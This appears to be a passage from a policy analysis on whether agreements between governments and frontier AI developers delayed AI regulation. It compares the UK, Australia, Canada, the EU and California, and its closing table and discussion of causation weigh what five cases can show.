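Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new AI safety regulator on 10 November. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that developers would have to assess risks, secure their models, publish safety frameworks, accept independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. The rules would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia and would carry financial penalties that ministers had not yet specified, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*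 (2026).

Australia is the best evidence in the comparison against the claim that such deals hold regulation back. It announced binding duties seven months after signing with Anthropic, when OpenAI and Microsoft also had large investments planned there. The breach probably explains much of the November package, but ministers had promised legislation before they knew about the breach. Deals could still delay regulation when no scandal pushes a government to act.

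Australia had so far only announced its law. British ministers also gave a date for consulting on one, in January 2025, and missed it. But if Australia keeps to its timetable, it will weaken Jonathan Reynolds's argument that no single country could pass an effective law. Australia has about 28 million people, well under half the UK's population, and also relies on American models. The developers' reaction will show whether a medium-sized country loses access to those models by regulating.

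### Canada's lapsed bill and its support for Cohere

Canada's AI bill had also failed before the government signed an agreement. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. It lapsed in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and ended the parliamentary session. The government signed its first memorandum with Cohere five months later.

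Cohere announced its agreement with Canada alongside its British one in June 2025, when its chief executive met both prime ministers in Ottawa. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* describes the two agreements as having similar aims, including better public services and AI security. The Canadian agreement also covers data centres, building on C$240 million of federal money for Cohere. Evan Solomon, Canada's new AI minister, was already wary of too much regulation, but said the old AI bill was "not gone".

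A second memorandum followed in August. The two sides would explore uses of AI across government and help Canada export the technology, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* reported that the memorandum was non-binding and that the government had not yet awarded Cohere any contracts through it. Canada was still relying on a voluntary code for advanced generative AI.

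Canada is a better example of industrial policy than of pressure from a frontier developer. British ministers were cautious about regulation because they hoped foreign companies would invest. Canadian ministers had already put public money into a domestic company, Cohere, and wanted it to succeed, so they might avoid a rule that hurt it even if it had nothing to withhold. Solomon's press secretary told BetaKit that considering home-grown technology for public use would help its credibility abroad.

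### The European Union and California

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, but Meta refused. Companies have continued to offer their models in the EU, and the Centre for the Governance of AI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed frontier releases.

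The EU later retreated on another part of the Act, after European companies including Airbus and Mistral had asked for a two-year pause. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by 16 months for some systems, to December 2027, and by a year for others, to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. When the amendment was still a proposal, IAPP cited it and Australia's plan as examples of governments responding to fears that regulation would deter investment and innovation. The EU does not appear to have had a memorandum with a frontier developer comparable to Britain's, so governments can give way to those fears without one. But the postponement left the main duties on frontier developers in place.

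California depends on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue more than Britain does, and it hosts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom still signed a frontier AI law in September 2025. Since January 2026 the law has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had accepted similar European or federal arrangements. None of the four companies moved its headquarters out of the state because of the law.

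Companies probably influenced what California's 2025 AI law required. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. The 2025 law mainly requires developers to disclose and follow safety practices that several of them already had, much as Peter Kyle's planned bill would have built on voluntary commitments. California also had agreements with Google and Microsoft on AI training, announced in August 2025. Newsom signed the law less than two months later, so these agreements did not prevent him from regulating the companies.

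### What five cases can support

| | Agreements | AI legislation at signing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Consultation already late | No frontier AI bill by early December 2026 |
| Australia | Anthropic and Microsoft, April 2026 | Guardrails dropped four months earlier | Binding duties announced in November 2026, with legislation due in early 2027 |
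| Canada | Cohere, June and August 2025 | Bill lapsed five months earlier | Voluntary code still in use in August 2025 |
| EU | None comparable | Not applicable | Frontier duties since August 2025; high-risk duties postponed |
| California | Google, Microsoft and others on training, August 2025 | Frontier bill already before the legislature | Law signed in September 2025 |

Five cases are too few to show much, although the table seems to support the critics. The EU and California have frontier AI laws, and the three national governments that signed broad memoranda had none when they signed. But if two of the five had laws for unrelated reasons, and each of the ten possible pairs was equally likely, this exact split would occur one time in ten. The order of events also doesn't fit the critics' explanation, because the proposed laws in Australia and Canada had failed before those governments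 signed.

The two groups also differ in ways other than the agreements that could explain the result. A company would give up far more by leaving the EU's market than by leaving Australia's, and it cannot easily move thousands of specialist staff out of California. Britain, Australia and Canada are much more alike, since all three have parliamentary governments and rely heavily on American technology, but all three signed agreements. A better control would be a similar country that had refused to sign one.

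Reverse causation is an even bigger problem. A government that already prefers light regulation is more likely to court AI companies, and the companies may be more willing to sign with it. Deals and weak rules would then appear together even if the deals had no effect. Australian ministers, for example, used the National AI Plan both to set aside the guardrails and to invite agreements. The British retreat needs more explanation than the Australian one, because British ministers were still promising a law a month before they signed with Anthropic.

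Changes within one country are more informative than differences between countries. Australia's memoranda stayed in place while its policy moved from relying on existing laws to introducing binding duties, which suggests that ministers' view of the risks mattered more than the agreements. If the bill due in early 2027 contains weaker duties than ministers announced in November, their correspondence with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI could show whether the companies had tied investment to those changes.
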